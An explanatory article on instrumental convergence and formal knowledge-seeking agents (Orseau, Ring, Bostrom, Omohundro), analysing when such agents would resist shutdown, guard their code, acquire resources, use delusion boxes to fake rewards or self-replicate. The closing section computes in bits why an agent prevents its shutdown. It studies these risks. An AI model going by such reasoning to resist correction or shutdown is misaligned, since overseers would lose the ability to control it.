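# Instrumental goals of knowledge-seeking AI systems and self-replication as a safety concern

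## What are instrumental goals, and what is a knowledge-seeking system?

An agent here means anything that chooses actions to bring about a result, such as a person, a company or a chess program. A final goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something it pursues because doing so helps it reach a final goal. The distinction matters for artificial intelligence because designers can, at best, choose a system's final goal, while its instrumental goals come from its own planning. A system built to find things out might therefore also come to resist shutdown, gather energy and equipment, or replicate itself, even if its designers did not intend this. Replicating itself means making a working copy that can run, and copy itself, independently.

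Some researchers expect systems with unrelated final goals to share a few instrumental goals, a thesis called instrumental convergence. The thesis is disputed, and the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow, for one, has used decision theory to test it.

### From a final goal to an instrumental one

Suppose someone who tends to oversleep has a job interview at nine in the morning. Their chance of arriving on time is 60% without an alarm and 95% with one. Arriving on time is worth 100 points to them, and being woken at half past six takes away 5. Setting the alarm has an expected value of 95 minus 5, or 90 points, compared with 60 for leaving it off. So they set the alarm, and if the clock has no battery, they buy one, even though they don't care about batteries for their own sake.

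The scores are expected utilities. A utility is a number for how much an agent prefers an outcome. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* defines an action's expected utility as the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by how likely the action is to lead to each. A planner that maximises expected utility picks the action with the highest average. It therefore values anything that makes a valued outcome more likely, and an instrumental goal is something it values only for this reason.

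The computer scientist Steve Omohundro applied the same reasoning to a robot whose only final goal is to play good chess. The robot can't play chess while it is switched off, so any action that leads to it being switched off scores badly. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, Omohundro (2016) reduced the argument to a single if-then sentence and reported that some lecture audiences had objected to it furiously.

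Omohundro argues in *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a conference talk from March 2008, that an advanced system would maximise expected utility because the alternatives waste resources. An agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will travel in circles, paying for every leg and never ending up better off by its own standards. Other agents can exploit such a loop for profit, and a system able to inspect and rewrite itself would have reason to remove it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom is more guarded in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), pointing out that an agent that does not expect to meet anyone clever enough to exploit its inconsistencies loses little by keeping them and saves the effort of removing them. The derivation of instrumental goals is therefore best read as a conditional claim that a system will favour the means to a result to the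 extent that it plans ahead for that result and plans well.

### The lists of Omohundro and Bostrom

The two standard lists of instrumental goals come from Omohundro's *The basic AI drives* (2008) and Bostrom's 2012 paper. The lists overlap heavily, but they group the goals differently.

| Instrumental goal | Omohundro | Bostrom |
|---|---|---|
| Self-preservation | Self-protection: preventing harm to the system | Self-preservation: being around later to work towards the goal |
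| Preservation of goals | Protecting the utility function from modification, and the system's way of measuring utility from corruption | Goal-content integrity: preventing changes to final goals |
| Self-improvement | Modelling its own operation, improving itself, making its goals explicit, acting more rationally | Cognitive enhancement: better reasoning and more information |
| Efficiency | Using resources efficiently | Technological perfection: better ways of turning inputs into valued outputs |
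| Resource acquisition | Acquiring resources | Acquiring resources |

The arguments for these instrumental goals differ in strength. Bostrom's argument for self-preservation requires a final goal that extends some way into the future, since an agent that cares only about the next second gains nothing by surviving longer. The argument for goal preservation is that a future version of the agent with different goals would pursue those instead. Bostrom considers this more basic than survival for software agents, because they can move between machines or be duplicated, so losing one running copy may not matter much. An agent might still change its goals to become a more trustworthy bargaining partner, or remove a rarely used part of them that takes up more storage than it is worth.

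Self-replication has no row in the table. *The nature of self-improving artificial intelligence* (Omohundro, 2007) names four drives: efficiency, self-preservation, resource acquisition and creativity. The 2008 talk mentions copying only as an illustration, when the chess robot breaks into other machines and copies itself there. *Autonomous Technology and the Greater Human Good* (Omohundro, 2013) lists replication alongside self-protection, resource acquisition and efficiency. But *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), which Omohundro partly excerpted from that paper, treats copying under self-protection, as one way of surviving damage. Bostrom gives replication no heading either, though he describes self-replicating space probes as a way to gather distant resources with little effort. Both authors mostly treat copying as a means to other instrumental goals, which puts it one step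 further from the final goal than self-preservation is.

### Why no instinct is needed, and what can outweigh the goal

Omohundro defines drives as "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". In people and animals a drive is something felt, like hunger, but a computer needs no feelings to have a drive in Omohundro's sense. A chess robot that guards its off switch need not fear death. Bostrom makes a comparison with filing tax returns, which is a fairly convergent instrumental goal in modern societies because it averts trouble that would get in the way of almost anything else a person wants. Nobody would say that human beings have a drive to file them.

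Designers could also build power-seeking in directly. *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (2025) analyses agents that receive a bonus for reaching states of high "empowerment", roughly those in which the agent has a lot of control over what happens next. Given two regions with the same short-term reward, such an agent prefers the one with more options. Its behaviour may look exactly like instrumental power-seeking, but it comes from the bonus, which designers can delete. An instrumental goal is harder to remove because it will come back for as long as the final goal and the circumstances make it useful.

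The words "unless explicitly counteracted" matter as much as the word "tendencies". An instrumental goal counts only for what it adds to the sum, and other terms may outweigh it. If the alarm clock would also wake a sick child, and the sleeper subtracts 50 for that, then setting the alarm scores 40 and not setting it scores 60, so the sleeper leaves it off. Suppose the chess robot expects to win 1,000 more games if it keeps running, and there is a 10% chance that its operator will switch it off for good tomorrow. Disabling the switch is then worth 100 games. If the designer has included a term that subtracts 500 for tampering with the switch, the robot will not disable it.

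A fixed penalty works only while the stakes stay below it. In this invented example, if the robot expects 10,000 games, disabling the switch is worth 1,000, which is more than the penalty. Omohundro also warns in the 2008 talk that penalties can be too narrow. A system given a kind of revulsion against modifying its own code might build a separate agent to carry out the modified computation. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) model the general point mathematically in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*. In their model, extra resources can only widen an agent's choice of actions, so an agent will take an action that increases its resources unless its utility function gives it a specific reason not to. Whether real objectives contain enough such reasons depends on how people design and train the systems, which the model cannot settle.

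### Three things called knowledge-seeking

People use the phrase "knowledge-seeking" for systems that have rather little in common, and a good deal of confusion comes from moving between them.

In the strict sense, a knowledge-seeking agent is one whose final goal is to learn as much as possible about its environment. Mark Ring and the computer scientist Laurent Orseau introduced a formal version in 2011. *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* (Orseau, 2011) developed it further, describing an idealised agent that needs no teacher to give it rewards and aims only to explore its world completely. Orseau explained the appeal in *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence* (2013), an interview with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety research organisation. A system that learns by collecting rewards must divide its effort between exploiting what it already knows and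 exploring for something better. A knowledge-seeking agent avoids this trade-off because exploring is its goal. Orseau also argued that an agent can fake rewards but not knowledge, because it already knows whatever it might plant in its surroundings.

Far more often, agents seek knowledge as a means to another goal. Bostrom expects agents of many kinds to value information because it improves their decisions. He cites the standard measure of this value, which is the expected value of the best decisions made with the information minus the expected value of the best decisions made without it. On this measure the value of information is never negative, and it is zero if the information will change no decision. Gathering information still takes time and effort, so an agent may rationally stay ignorant. Bostrom's example is the sea squirt, whose larva swims about until it finds a suitable rock,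 attaches itself permanently and digests part of its own brain. *MISR* (2024), a set of tests for AI agents, also uses "knowledge seeking" to mean seeking knowledge as a means. In its knowledge-seeking tasks, an agent either searches an unfamiliar computer environment for the answers to set questions or explores it freely after hearing that questions will follow, so even the free exploration serves a later purpose.

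A knowledge-seeking agent will use resources to learn a new fact even if the fact can't change any of its decisions, while an agent that values information only as a means to other goals will not.

Systems that people build to do research for them may or may not have knowledge as a goal. Benson-Tilsen and Soares repeat Soares's example of a highly capable system that is directed to cure cancer and kidnaps test subjects or multiplies robotic laboratories at the expense of the biosphere. They also recall the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky's speculation that a system trying to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, might consume the Earth to build supercomputers. (An AI-assisted proof arrived in November 2026 without any such behaviour, which is some evidence of how much computing the problem needed, but weaker evidence of what a planner would do if it needed more.)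 In both examples the final goal is a cure or a proof, and curiosity plays no part. A research system might even have no goals of its own. Everitt, Lea and Hutter (2018), in *AGI Safety Literature Review*, report the researcher Eric Drexler's view that a collection of specialised AI tools could carry out AI research at a superhuman level with no goal-pursuing agent among them. They contrast this with the worry of Bostrom and the writer Gwern that the incentives to turn such tools into agents would be too strong to resist.

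Orseau's claim that knowledge cannot be faked therefore applies only to knowledge-seeking agents in the strict sense. A research system rewarded when people approve of its reports could gain approval for false findings. The convergence thesis predicts that nearly all capable planners will gather information, so observing a system do so reveals little about its final goal. The stories about cancer and the Riemann hypothesis concern research systems that pursue a result in the world. Applying their lesson to an agent whose final goal is knowledge requires a further argument, which depends on how the designers define "knowledge" and how far ahead the agent looks.

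One of Bostrom's favourite examples, a system whose only final goal is to calculate the decimals of pi, falls between these categories. It seems to seek knowledge, but Orseau's sort of agent would learn nothing from the digits. Everitt and colleagues point out that standard probability theory treats an agent as knowing all the logical consequences of its beliefs, and the digits of pi follow logically from pi's definition. The pi calculator's goal is to carry out a computation, which is why it needs hardware.

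### Capability and propensity

All of these arguments concern what a system would do unasked, but much of the available evidence concerns what systems can do when someone tells them to. Researchers now distinguish the two as propensity and capability. A capability is what a system can do, and *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) informally defines a propensity as what a system tends to do.

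Capabilities and propensities also have to be measured differently, because more capability never hurts on a test of capability, whereas a system can have too much or too little of a propensity. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a choice between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The expected winnings are $10, $15 and $5, so the 50% chance of $30 is best on average. A system that avoids risk too strongly takes the $10, and a reckless one gambles on the $500, though either might be able to calculate the expected winnings. In the usual model of capability, the probability of success is σ(*a*(*θ* − *b*)), where *θ* is the system's level, *b* the difficulty of the task, *a* the sharpness of the transition and σ an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. The paper models propensities by multiplying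 two such curves, one rising at a lower limit and the other falling at an upper limit, and rescaling the product. The resulting curve rises to an ideal band in the middle and then falls. In tests on six families of language models, capabilities and propensities together predicted behaviour better than either did separately.

There are still few tests for the propensities that matter most here. The test battery of Romero and colleagues covers 28 traits, including risk aversion, intrinsic motivation and the need for power, but has no scale for self-preservation or self-replication. Its questions are also rough. When a second language model labelled each question with the range of trait levels it called for, the labels matched the intended range exactly in 30.5% of cases and were within one level at both ends in 83.2%. This exercise checked the questions and did not measure any AI system's propensities.

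Self-replication is generally dangerous only if a system is both able to copy itself and tends to try. Without that tendency, a capable system will not spread on its own initiative. However, a person can supply a missing tendency, though not a missing ability, with a single instruction. An experiment in which a model copies itself on request is therefore direct evidence about misuse, but only indirect evidence about instrumental goals.

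## How can the goal of gaining knowledge be defined exactly?

Working out a knowledge-seeking agent's instrumental goals requires knowing exactly what it maximises, and "learn as much as possible" is too vague. For example, nobody can predict the pictures on a television showing static. An agent that counts every unpredictable observation as knowledge would watch the static forever, while an agent that counts only changes in its beliefs about the world would soon turn to something else. Researchers have written both goals as formulas.

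### The agent and its hypotheses

In the standard model, an agent chooses an action at each step and its environment returns an observation. The sequence of actions and observations so far is the history, and a policy is a rule for choosing the next action after any history. The model assumes very little else, so the environment may be random, the agent may see only a small part of it, and the effects of an action may show up much later.

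The agent doesn't know which environment it is in. It starts with a set of hypotheses, each of which gives a probability for every observation after every history and action. It also has a prior, a set of weights for how plausible each hypothesis is before any evidence comes in. To make a prediction, the agent averages over its hypotheses. If *w*(*h*) is the current weight of hypothesis *h*, and *P*(*e* | *h*, *a*) is the probability of observation *e* after action *a* if *h* is true, then the averaged prediction is

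*M*(*e* | *a*) = Σₕ *w*(*h*) *P*(*e* | *h*, *a*).

When the observation arrives, the agent applies Bayes' rule, multiplying each weight by *P*(*e* | *h*, *a*) / *M*(*e* | *a*). Suppose a robot in a maze has two equally plausible hypotheses about a lever. Under the first, pulling the lever opens a door 90% of the time, and under the second, 20% of the time. The robot therefore predicts a 55% chance that the door will open if it pulls the lever. If the door does open, the weight of the first hypothesis rises from 50% to 50% × 90/55, or about 82%.

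To choose an action, the agent also needs a utility function, which scores histories, and a horizon. It works backwards from the horizon. For the last step, it picks the action with the highest expected utility. For the step before, it also counts the utility it can then expect from the last step, and so on back to the present. The calculation accounts for the agent's future learning, since each possible observation would change its weights and therefore its later choices.

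AIXI, an idealised agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, applies this procedure to every environment that a computer program could generate. If the shortest program that generates a hypothesis is *K* bits long, the hypothesis starts with a weight of 2 to the power −*K*, so each extra bit halves the weight. AIXI's utility is a numerical reward that it receives with each observation.

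AIXI explores only when it expects exploration to increase its reward, and this can fail badly. In *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, Leike (2016) constructed a prior that makes AIXI stick to almost any chosen policy. The prior gives high weight to environments in which any deviation from that policy brings zero reward forever. As long as AIXI still expects some reward from the policy, it never deviates, so it never learns that the danger isn't real. One way around this problem is to make knowledge the goal. According to *AIXIjs*, Aslanides's online demonstration of these agents, knowledge-seeking agents plan as AIXI does and differ only in their utility function.

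### Rewarding improbable histories

In Orseau's first definition, the utility of a history is the negative of its probability under the agent's prior, so less probable histories have higher utility.

The reason this produces a search for knowledge is clearest in a deterministic environment, where each hypothesis allows exactly one observation after each action. A hypothesis then gives the history a probability of 1 if all its predictions so far have been correct and 0 otherwise. The prior probability of the history therefore equals the total prior weight of the hypotheses that have not been refuted, so an agent that minimizes this probability will try to refute as much as it can.

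When the agent has four equally plausible hypotheses, it picks an experiment that divides them two against two. Half the weight remains whatever the result, so the expected utility is −0.5. An experiment that sets one hypothesis against the other three leaves a quarter of the weight with probability 1/4 and three quarters with probability 3/4, so its expected utility is −0.625. If all four predict the same result, the experiment refutes nothing and scores −1.

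A second version of the utility is minus the logarithm of the probability. Its expected value is the Shannon entropy of the result, the standard measure of unpredictability. This is 1 bit for the even split, 0.81 bits for one against three, and 0 when all four agree. The two versions rank these experiments alike but treat rare events differently. An observation with a probability of one in a million scores barely higher than one with a probability of one in a thousand under the first version, but about 10 bits higher under the second. Aslanides, Leike and Hutter (2017) call both kinds of agent entropy-seeking in *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, and note that the logarithmic utility has no upper limit, which is a problem for planning programs that need to know the range of possible scores.

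In a random environment, a history can be improbable without refuting any hypothesis. Any particular sequence of a thousand fair coin tosses has a probability of 2 to the power −1,000, even for an agent that already knew the coin was fair. An entropy-seeking agent would value such a history highly although it rules nothing out.

### Information gain

Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments*, defined an agent that does not count noise as information. Its utility is the reduction in its uncertainty about which hypothesis is true. The measure of that uncertainty is again entropy, this time the entropy of the agent's weights: 1 bit for two equally plausible hypotheses, and 0 once a single hypothesis has all the weight. The expected information gain of an action is

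IG(*a*) = Σₕ *w*(*h*) Σₑ *P*(*e* | *h*, *a*) log₂ [*P*(*e* | *h*, *a*) / *M*(*e* | *a*)].

The fraction compares one hypothesis's probability for an observation with the agent's averaged prediction. If all the hypotheses agree, the fraction is 1, its logarithm is 0, and the agent expects to learn nothing, however unpredictable the observation is. The inner sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another.

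The formula for expected information gain can be rearranged as the entropy of the agent's prediction minus the average entropy that would remain if the agent knew which hypothesis was true. The second term measures noise. It is zero in deterministic environments, so entropy-seeking (in its logarithmic form) and information-seeking coincide there, as Leike notes.

Suppose an agent has two equally likely hypotheses and three possible actions. Action A always gives one result if the first hypothesis is true and a different result if the second is true. Action B gives one of eight equally likely results, whichever hypothesis is true. Action C gives the same result as A 90% of the time, and the result A would give under the other hypothesis 10% of the time.

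| Action | Expected utility, minus the probability | Entropy of the result | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: a reliable test | −0.5 | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| B: pure noise | −0.125 | 3 bits | 0 bits |
| C: an unreliable test | −0.5 | 1 bit | 0.53 bits |

For A, the averaged prediction gives each result a probability of 1/2. The first utility is therefore −(1/4 + 1/4), or −0.5, the entropy is 1 bit, and the information gain is log₂ (1 / 0.5), or 1 bit, under either hypothesis. For B, each of the eight results has a probability of 1/8, so the first utility is −8/64, or −0.125, and the entropy is 3 bits. But both hypotheses give the same probabilities for B, so the information gain is zero. Both entropy-seeking agents therefore choose B, while the information-seeking agent chooses A. The entropy-seeking agents are also indifferent between A and C, though C provides much less information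 about which hypothesis is true.

The problem gets worse when the choice is repeated. Over ten steps, an agent with the logarithmic utility expects 30 bits from choosing B every time, but only 28 from choosing A once and B nine times. It therefore never finds out which hypothesis is true, although it could by choosing A once. The information-seeking agent can gain 1 bit in total, and it gains nothing more from any action after choosing A.

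Expected gain is never negative, but a single observation can leave an agent less certain. If surprising evidence moves its weights from 90:10 to 50:50, their entropy rises from 0.47 bits to 1 bit, so the realised gain is negative. *Planning to Be Surprised* (Sun, Gomez and Schmidhuber, 2011) instead measures gain as the distance between the old weights and the new, which is 0.74 bits in this example. Both measures have the same expected value before the observation, so agents that plan with either one choose the same actions.

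The definition doesn't account for how important information is. A bit about the cause of a disease counts as much as a bit about the arrangement of pebbles on a beach if both distinguish equally well between the agent's hypotheses. Orseau's goal is objective only once someone has chosen the set of hypotheses and the prior, and that choice determines which information the agent will value.

### Planning for information, and how much there is to gain

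An agent that always took the most informative next action would often do badly. To reach an unexplored room, it may have to walk down a corridor it already knows perfectly, where every step has an information gain of zero. Sun and colleagues defined the "curiosity value" of an action as its immediate expected gain plus the gain the agent can expect from the situation that follows. Under this definition, walking down the corridor is an instrumental goal, because its value comes from the room it leads to. They proved that choosing the action with the highest curiosity value at every step maximises the total expected gain over a fixed lifetime.

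How long such an agent can keep gaining information depends on its hypotheses. With a hundred equally plausible ones, it can gain at most log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits. But Sun and colleagues show that the expected gain from tossing a coin of unknown bias grows with the logarithm of the number of tosses and has no upper limit. Each further toss refines the estimate by less, yet an agent with an infinite horizon would assign the tossing an infinite value.

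The usual remedy is discounting, which gives later gains less weight. But Sun and colleagues constructed a case in which discounting fails because new gambling machines keep becoming available and the most informative one offers more and more to learn. The curiosity value stays finite only if the information in the environment, or its rate of growth, has a limit. Leike mentions another condition, a prior with finite entropy, which works over an infinite horizon. So the definition of the goal alone does not determine whether a knowledge-seeking agent's task is finite or endless.

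### What the agents come to learn

A reward-seeking agent such as AIXI learns to predict how well its own policy will do. It does not generally learn what would have happened if it had acted otherwise, so it may miss a better policy.

*On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) collects results on knowledge-seeking agents from Orseau and others. For both entropy-seeking and information-seeking agents, the value of the agent's actions converges to the best achievable value in every deterministic environment that a computer could generate. The information-seeking agent also learns to predict the results of actions it does not take. Orseau and colleagues proved this for random environments too, with any prior over any list of hypotheses. They also showed that the agent avoids inescapable traps, which bears on whether it would protect itself.

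These are strong results about an idealised learner. They assume that the agent's hypotheses include the true environment from the start, and they describe what happens in the limit, with no guarantee of how soon. Learning to predict also does not always mean identifying a single true hypothesis. For example, no observation before next Tuesday can distinguish the hypothesis that emeralds are green from the hypothesis that they are green until then and blue afterwards. The results also assume that the observations are genuine, but an agent with access to a delusion box could replace them with false ones.

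### The noisy tile

Aslanides and colleagues put the agents into small computer mazes, most of them ten tiles by ten. An agent could move in four directions or stand still, and it saw only whether each neighbouring tile was a wall. One tile held a dispenser that gave 100 points with a probability of 75% at each step, and only these points distinguished it from an empty tile. The agents planned six steps ahead by simulating 600 possible futures, and the researchers averaged the results over 50 runs.

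The researchers also considered a tile that produces random observations, drawn from so many possibilities that each one is less probable than anything the agent could expect to find by exploring. When this tile was next to the starting point, both kinds of entropy-seeking agent stopped exploring and stayed at the tile. The information-seeking agent explored the maze instead, because watching the tile would not have changed its beliefs.

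Entropy-seeking agents got stuck even without a purpose-built trap. In one version of the experiment, the agents knew the layout of the maze and were uncertain only about which tile held the dispenser. Once they had found it, its irregular payouts were the only unpredictable thing left, so the entropy-seeking agents stayed there permanently. They would have looked as if they were seeking the reward, although they were indifferent to it. The information-seeking agent had nothing more to learn after finding the dispenser, so it valued all actions equally and moved at random. After 200 steps it had visited 77% of the reachable tiles on average, compared with about 66% for the entropy-seeking agents, partly because of this random movement.

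In a second version, the agents had separate beliefs about every tile, so finding the dispenser gave them no information about the rest of the maze. The information-seeking agent now visited 99% of the tiles. The entropy-seekers reached 87% with the first of Orseau's utilities and 73% with the logarithmic one.

The maze and the information-seeking goal were essentially the same in both versions, and only the hypotheses differed. An agent that thinks there is one open question stops seeking information once it has the answer, while an agent that is unsure about everything continues. The experiments support the theory on noise, but they also show how much of an agent's apparent curiosity comes from the way its designers set up its beliefs. They were also an easy test, because the designers knew exactly which features of the maze could vary and wrote the hypotheses to match. A robot in a real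 building has no list of what can vary, and may mistake a pattern it can't represent for noise, or noise for a pattern.

### From an uncomputable ideal to practical curiosity

Information gain can be calculated by hand when there are only two hypotheses. It becomes uncomputable when the hypotheses are all possible programs, because some programs run forever without producing the next observation, and no general method can identify them.

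Leike and Hutter measured how serious this is. They showed that for any finite horizon and any margin of error, some policy within that margin of the best is "limit computable". This means a program can keep producing guesses about the right action that eventually settle on the correct answer, but nobody can tell at any given moment whether they have settled. For exactly optimal policies, their proof needs the same procedure with the help of a halting oracle, an imaginary device that reports whether a program will ever stop. They expected that nobody could improve on this bound, but did not prove it.

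Programs that stop producing output also cause a subtler problem. In an example by Leike and Hutter, one action distinguishes two hypotheses but yields an observation only 10% of the time, and otherwise the world ends. Another action yields an observation half the time but distinguishes nothing. A carelessly defined entropy-seeking agent scores the first action at 0.43 bits and the second at 0.5, so it chooses the second, even though the observations contain no noise. Rescaling the agent's probabilities so that they add up to 1 fixes the problem.

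In practice, the amount of computation required matters more than whether the problem is computable at all. Sun and colleagues calculated that each further step of exact planning multiplies the computation by the number of actions times the number of possible observations. With ten of each, looking six steps ahead takes roughly a trillion evaluations. Listing the hypotheses is no easier, since even a six-by-six grid with only two kinds of tile has about 70 billion possible layouts, as Aslanides and colleagues point out. Sun and colleagues found a workable approximation for environments with a modest number of states, in which the next state depends only on the present state and action. The agent treats its current beliefs as fixed, solves the resulting planning problem by standard methods, acts, updates its beliefs, and repeats the process.

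Larger learning systems use cruder substitutes, usually as a bonus on top of an ordinary reward. The simplest is prediction error, where the system trains a model to predict its next observation and receives a bonus whenever the model is wrong. If the error is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the observation, this bonus is the same as the logarithmic entropy-seeking utility, so it also rewards the system for observing static. Even a perfect model of action B in the table would have an error of 3 bits every time.

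Another approach trains several models and rewards the agent where their predictions differ. Models with enough experience of a fair coin all predict 50%, so the coin stops producing a reward, but their predictions about an unvisited room still differ. VIME, a method from 2016, comes closer to the formal definition. It keeps a probability distribution over the settings of a neural network and rewards the agent for observations that change this distribution. This reward is an estimate of information gain, with the network's possible settings as the hypotheses, and it is only as good as the network's estimate of its own uncertainty.

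Other methods combine the pursuit of knowledge with another goal from the start. BayesExp, which the computer scientist Tor Lattimore designed in 2013, pursues reward like AIXI. It temporarily switches to seeking information whenever the expected information gain exceeds a threshold that falls over time. *Expected Free Energy-based Planning* (2025) builds on active inference, a theory that treats perception, learning and action as ways of reducing surprise. Such an agent minimises a single quantity with two components, one for reaching preferred outcomes and one for resolving uncertainty.

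Designers mostly add curiosity bonuses because exploring helps a system perform better at something else. But the system maximises the bonus along with its ordinary reward. If the bonus is 5 points per bit of information, the system will give up as many as 5 points of ordinary reward to gain one bit. A bonus for information gain fades as the system runs out of things to learn, but a bonus for prediction error lasts as long as the system can observe unpredictable noise.

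## Would a knowledge-seeking system protect itself?

A knowledge-seeking agent that plans far enough ahead will usually protect itself, because it can't learn anything after someone switches it off. But survival is only a means to learning, so the agent will also take risks, and may even accept its own destruction, if it can learn more that way. How much risk it accepts depends on details of its goal that designers could easily overlook.

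*Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) compares knowledge-seeking with three other goals. The four agents all plan as AIXI does and differ only in their utility functions and in how they weight the future.

| Agent | What gives it utility | How it counts the future |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking | The reward in each observation, from 0 to 1 | All steps up to a fixed horizon count equally |
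| Goal-seeking | Observing that it has reached its goal, which can happen only once | Each step of delay halves the value |
| Prediction-seeking | Each correct prediction of its next observation | All steps up to a fixed horizon count equally |
| Knowledge-seeking | A history with a low prior probability, which means having refuted many hypotheses | Only the history at the horizon counts |

### The delusion box

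A delusion box is a hypothetical device between the world and an agent's senses. At each step, the agent sends the box a small program, which the box applies to the incoming observation before passing the result to the agent. The box represents any shortcut an agent could use to control its own inputs, such as reprogramming the hardware that delivers its rewards.

The reward-seeking agent uses the box to show itself a reward of 1 at every step, and it needn't be certain that the box exists. Let P(DB) be the probability it assigns to there being a box, and r̄ the average reward it expects if there is one and it leaves the box alone. Using the box is worth at least P(DB) × 1, even if the agent earns nothing when there turns out to be no box. Leaving it alone is worth at most P(DB) × r̄ + (1 − P(DB)) × 1, which assumes a perfect score when there is no box. The agent will therefore use the box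 at the latest when

P(DB) > 1/(2 − r̄).

If r̄ is 0.5, the threshold is 1/1.5, or about 67%. At a probability of 70%, for example, using the box is worth at least 0.70, and ignoring it is worth at most 0.35 + 0.30, or 0.65. An agent that can earn 0.9 honestly may not use the box until it is 91% sure. But if the box is real, exploration can bring the agent arbitrarily close to certainty, so a high honest reward only delays the switch to using the box.

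The goal-seeking agent can use the box to fake the evidence of success. Suppose the shortest convincing sequence of observations takes 3 steps and really reaching the goal takes 10. Faking success is then worth at least P(DB) × 2⁻³, where P(DB) is the probability the agent assigns to the box existing, while really reaching the goal is worth 2⁻¹⁰. The agent will therefore cheat even if it thinks there is only a 1% chance that the box exists. The prediction-seeking agent programs the box to produce a sequence that it can predict perfectly. It makes fewer errors learning that the box exists than learning how the rest of the world works, so it discovers this option early.

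The knowledge-seeking agent learns little from observations it wrote itself. Suppose it starts with sixteen equally plausible hypotheses, eight of which include a delusion box. Trying the box can refute the eight that don't, leaving half the prior weight and a score of −0.5. The faked observations can't distinguish between the remaining eight, but genuine observations could refute seven of them and raise the score to −1/16. The agent may therefore experiment with the box, but it won't use it all the time.

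This conclusion depends on the box running an ordinary program with no source of randomness. If the box could generate noise, the agent in the table would get stuck there, as the entropy-seeking agents did at the noisy tile. An agent that maximises information gain would still ignore the box.

### Survival as the whole goal or as a means

Ring and Orseau then let the environment read and rewrite the agent's code. For comparison, they defined a survival agent, whose utility is 1 whenever its code is unchanged and 0 otherwise.

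They analysed a simple case in which the environment can change the agent's code in only one way, by turning the agent into a "simpleton" that always takes the same action. If this happens to a reward-seeking agent, the simpleton sets the delusion box to show a reward of 0. While intact, the agent uses the box to get a reward of 1 at every step. Its reward is therefore 1 exactly when its code is unchanged, so its utility function is the same as the survival agent's. The task that the designers meant to reward no longer affects its behaviour, and its only remaining goal is to guard its code. It is well placed to do so because it needs to fake only the reward and can still see everything else.

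A prediction-seeking agent ends up in a similar position, but it has to replace all its observations with predictable ones, so it can't see threats coming. For a goal-seeking agent, the outcome depends on the goal. The agent might look for a safe place to use the box, and Ring and Orseau mention hiding, eliminating threats and negotiating as ways to make a place safe.

The knowledge-seeking agent also has to prevent the environment from rewriting it, since a simpleton can't choose informative actions. It also needs something to learn from, which Ring and Orseau illustrate with a related agent that scores 1 whenever an observation differs from its prediction. That agent must remain intelligent to be surprised, but it won't be surprised if it is locked in an empty vault either. The knowledge-seeking agent therefore keeps investigating the world, though the threat of death makes it "somewhat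 more timorous". A pure survival agent may stop exploring altogether. If an action once erased its code for a step, it eventually stops trying that action for good, so it won't find out if the action has since become harmless.

Ring and Orseau concluded that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best suited for building a general intelligence, because it alone behaves as its designers intended. Their conclusion is about whether an agent deceives itself, and it gives little assurance that the agent would let someone switch it off. Reward-seeking and knowledge-seeking agents both have a reason to resist, and the knowledge-seeking agent also has a reason to keep acting on the world once it is safe from shutdown.

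The formal notation also makes the results look firmer than they are. Ring and Orseau call them "statements" and "arguments" rather than theorems and proofs, and the equivalence with the survival agent covers only the simple case with one possible alteration. Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, notes that the arguments are not complete proofs and objects that the knowledge-seeking agent has a very specialised utility function and way of weighting the future. Because people will want AI systems for many other purposes, Hibbard proposes avoiding self-deception more generally by calculating utility from the agent's learned model of the world instead of directly from its observations.

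In one of Hibbard's two examples, an agent has to predict the position of a switch that takes a new random position every four steps. An agent that watches the switch gets three steps out of four right and guesses the other, for an average score of 0.875. If it overrides its observations, it loses track of the switch and averages 0.5. It therefore keeps watching, even though its goal is to match the switch rather than to learn. Two examples don't prove a general rule, and Hibbard acknowledges that an agent with a perfect model of a deterministic world would have no need to keep observing. The method also fails if the designers' description of the goal matches nothing in the agent's model. Still, the examples show that agents with goals other than seeking knowledge can also have a reason to keep their senses working.

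### The cost of a shutdown in bits

Suppose an information-seeking agent is running a study that yields 1 bit a day for 100 days. There is a 20% chance that its operators will shut it down for good on day one, before it has learned anything. The agent can prevent this, but it would lose five days of study.

If the agent does nothing, it expects 0.8 × 100 = 80 bits. If it prevents the shutdown, it gets 95 bits, so it prevents the shutdown. The computer scientist Stuart Russell put the general argument as "You can't fetch the coffee if you're dead", a line that *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) uses to introduce self-preservation. In this example, prevention is worthwhile only if it takes less than 20 days, because a 20% chance of losing 100 days is an expected loss of 20 days. At exactly 20 days, the agent is indifferent between preventing the shutdown and risking it.

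The limit is generous. If the agent's precautions only halve the risk, it expects 0.9 × 95 = 85.5 bits, which is still better than 80. Making the study less informative doesn't remove the incentive. If the study yields a thousandth of a bit a day, the comparison is between 0.08 and 0.095 bits, and an agent with no other use for its time will still prevent the shutdown. It becomes indifferent only when it has nothing left to learn. If the operators would instead switch the agent off for ten days and then let it resume, the expected loss is 20% of 10 bits, or 2 bits, which is less than the 5 bits it would lose by spending five days on precautions.

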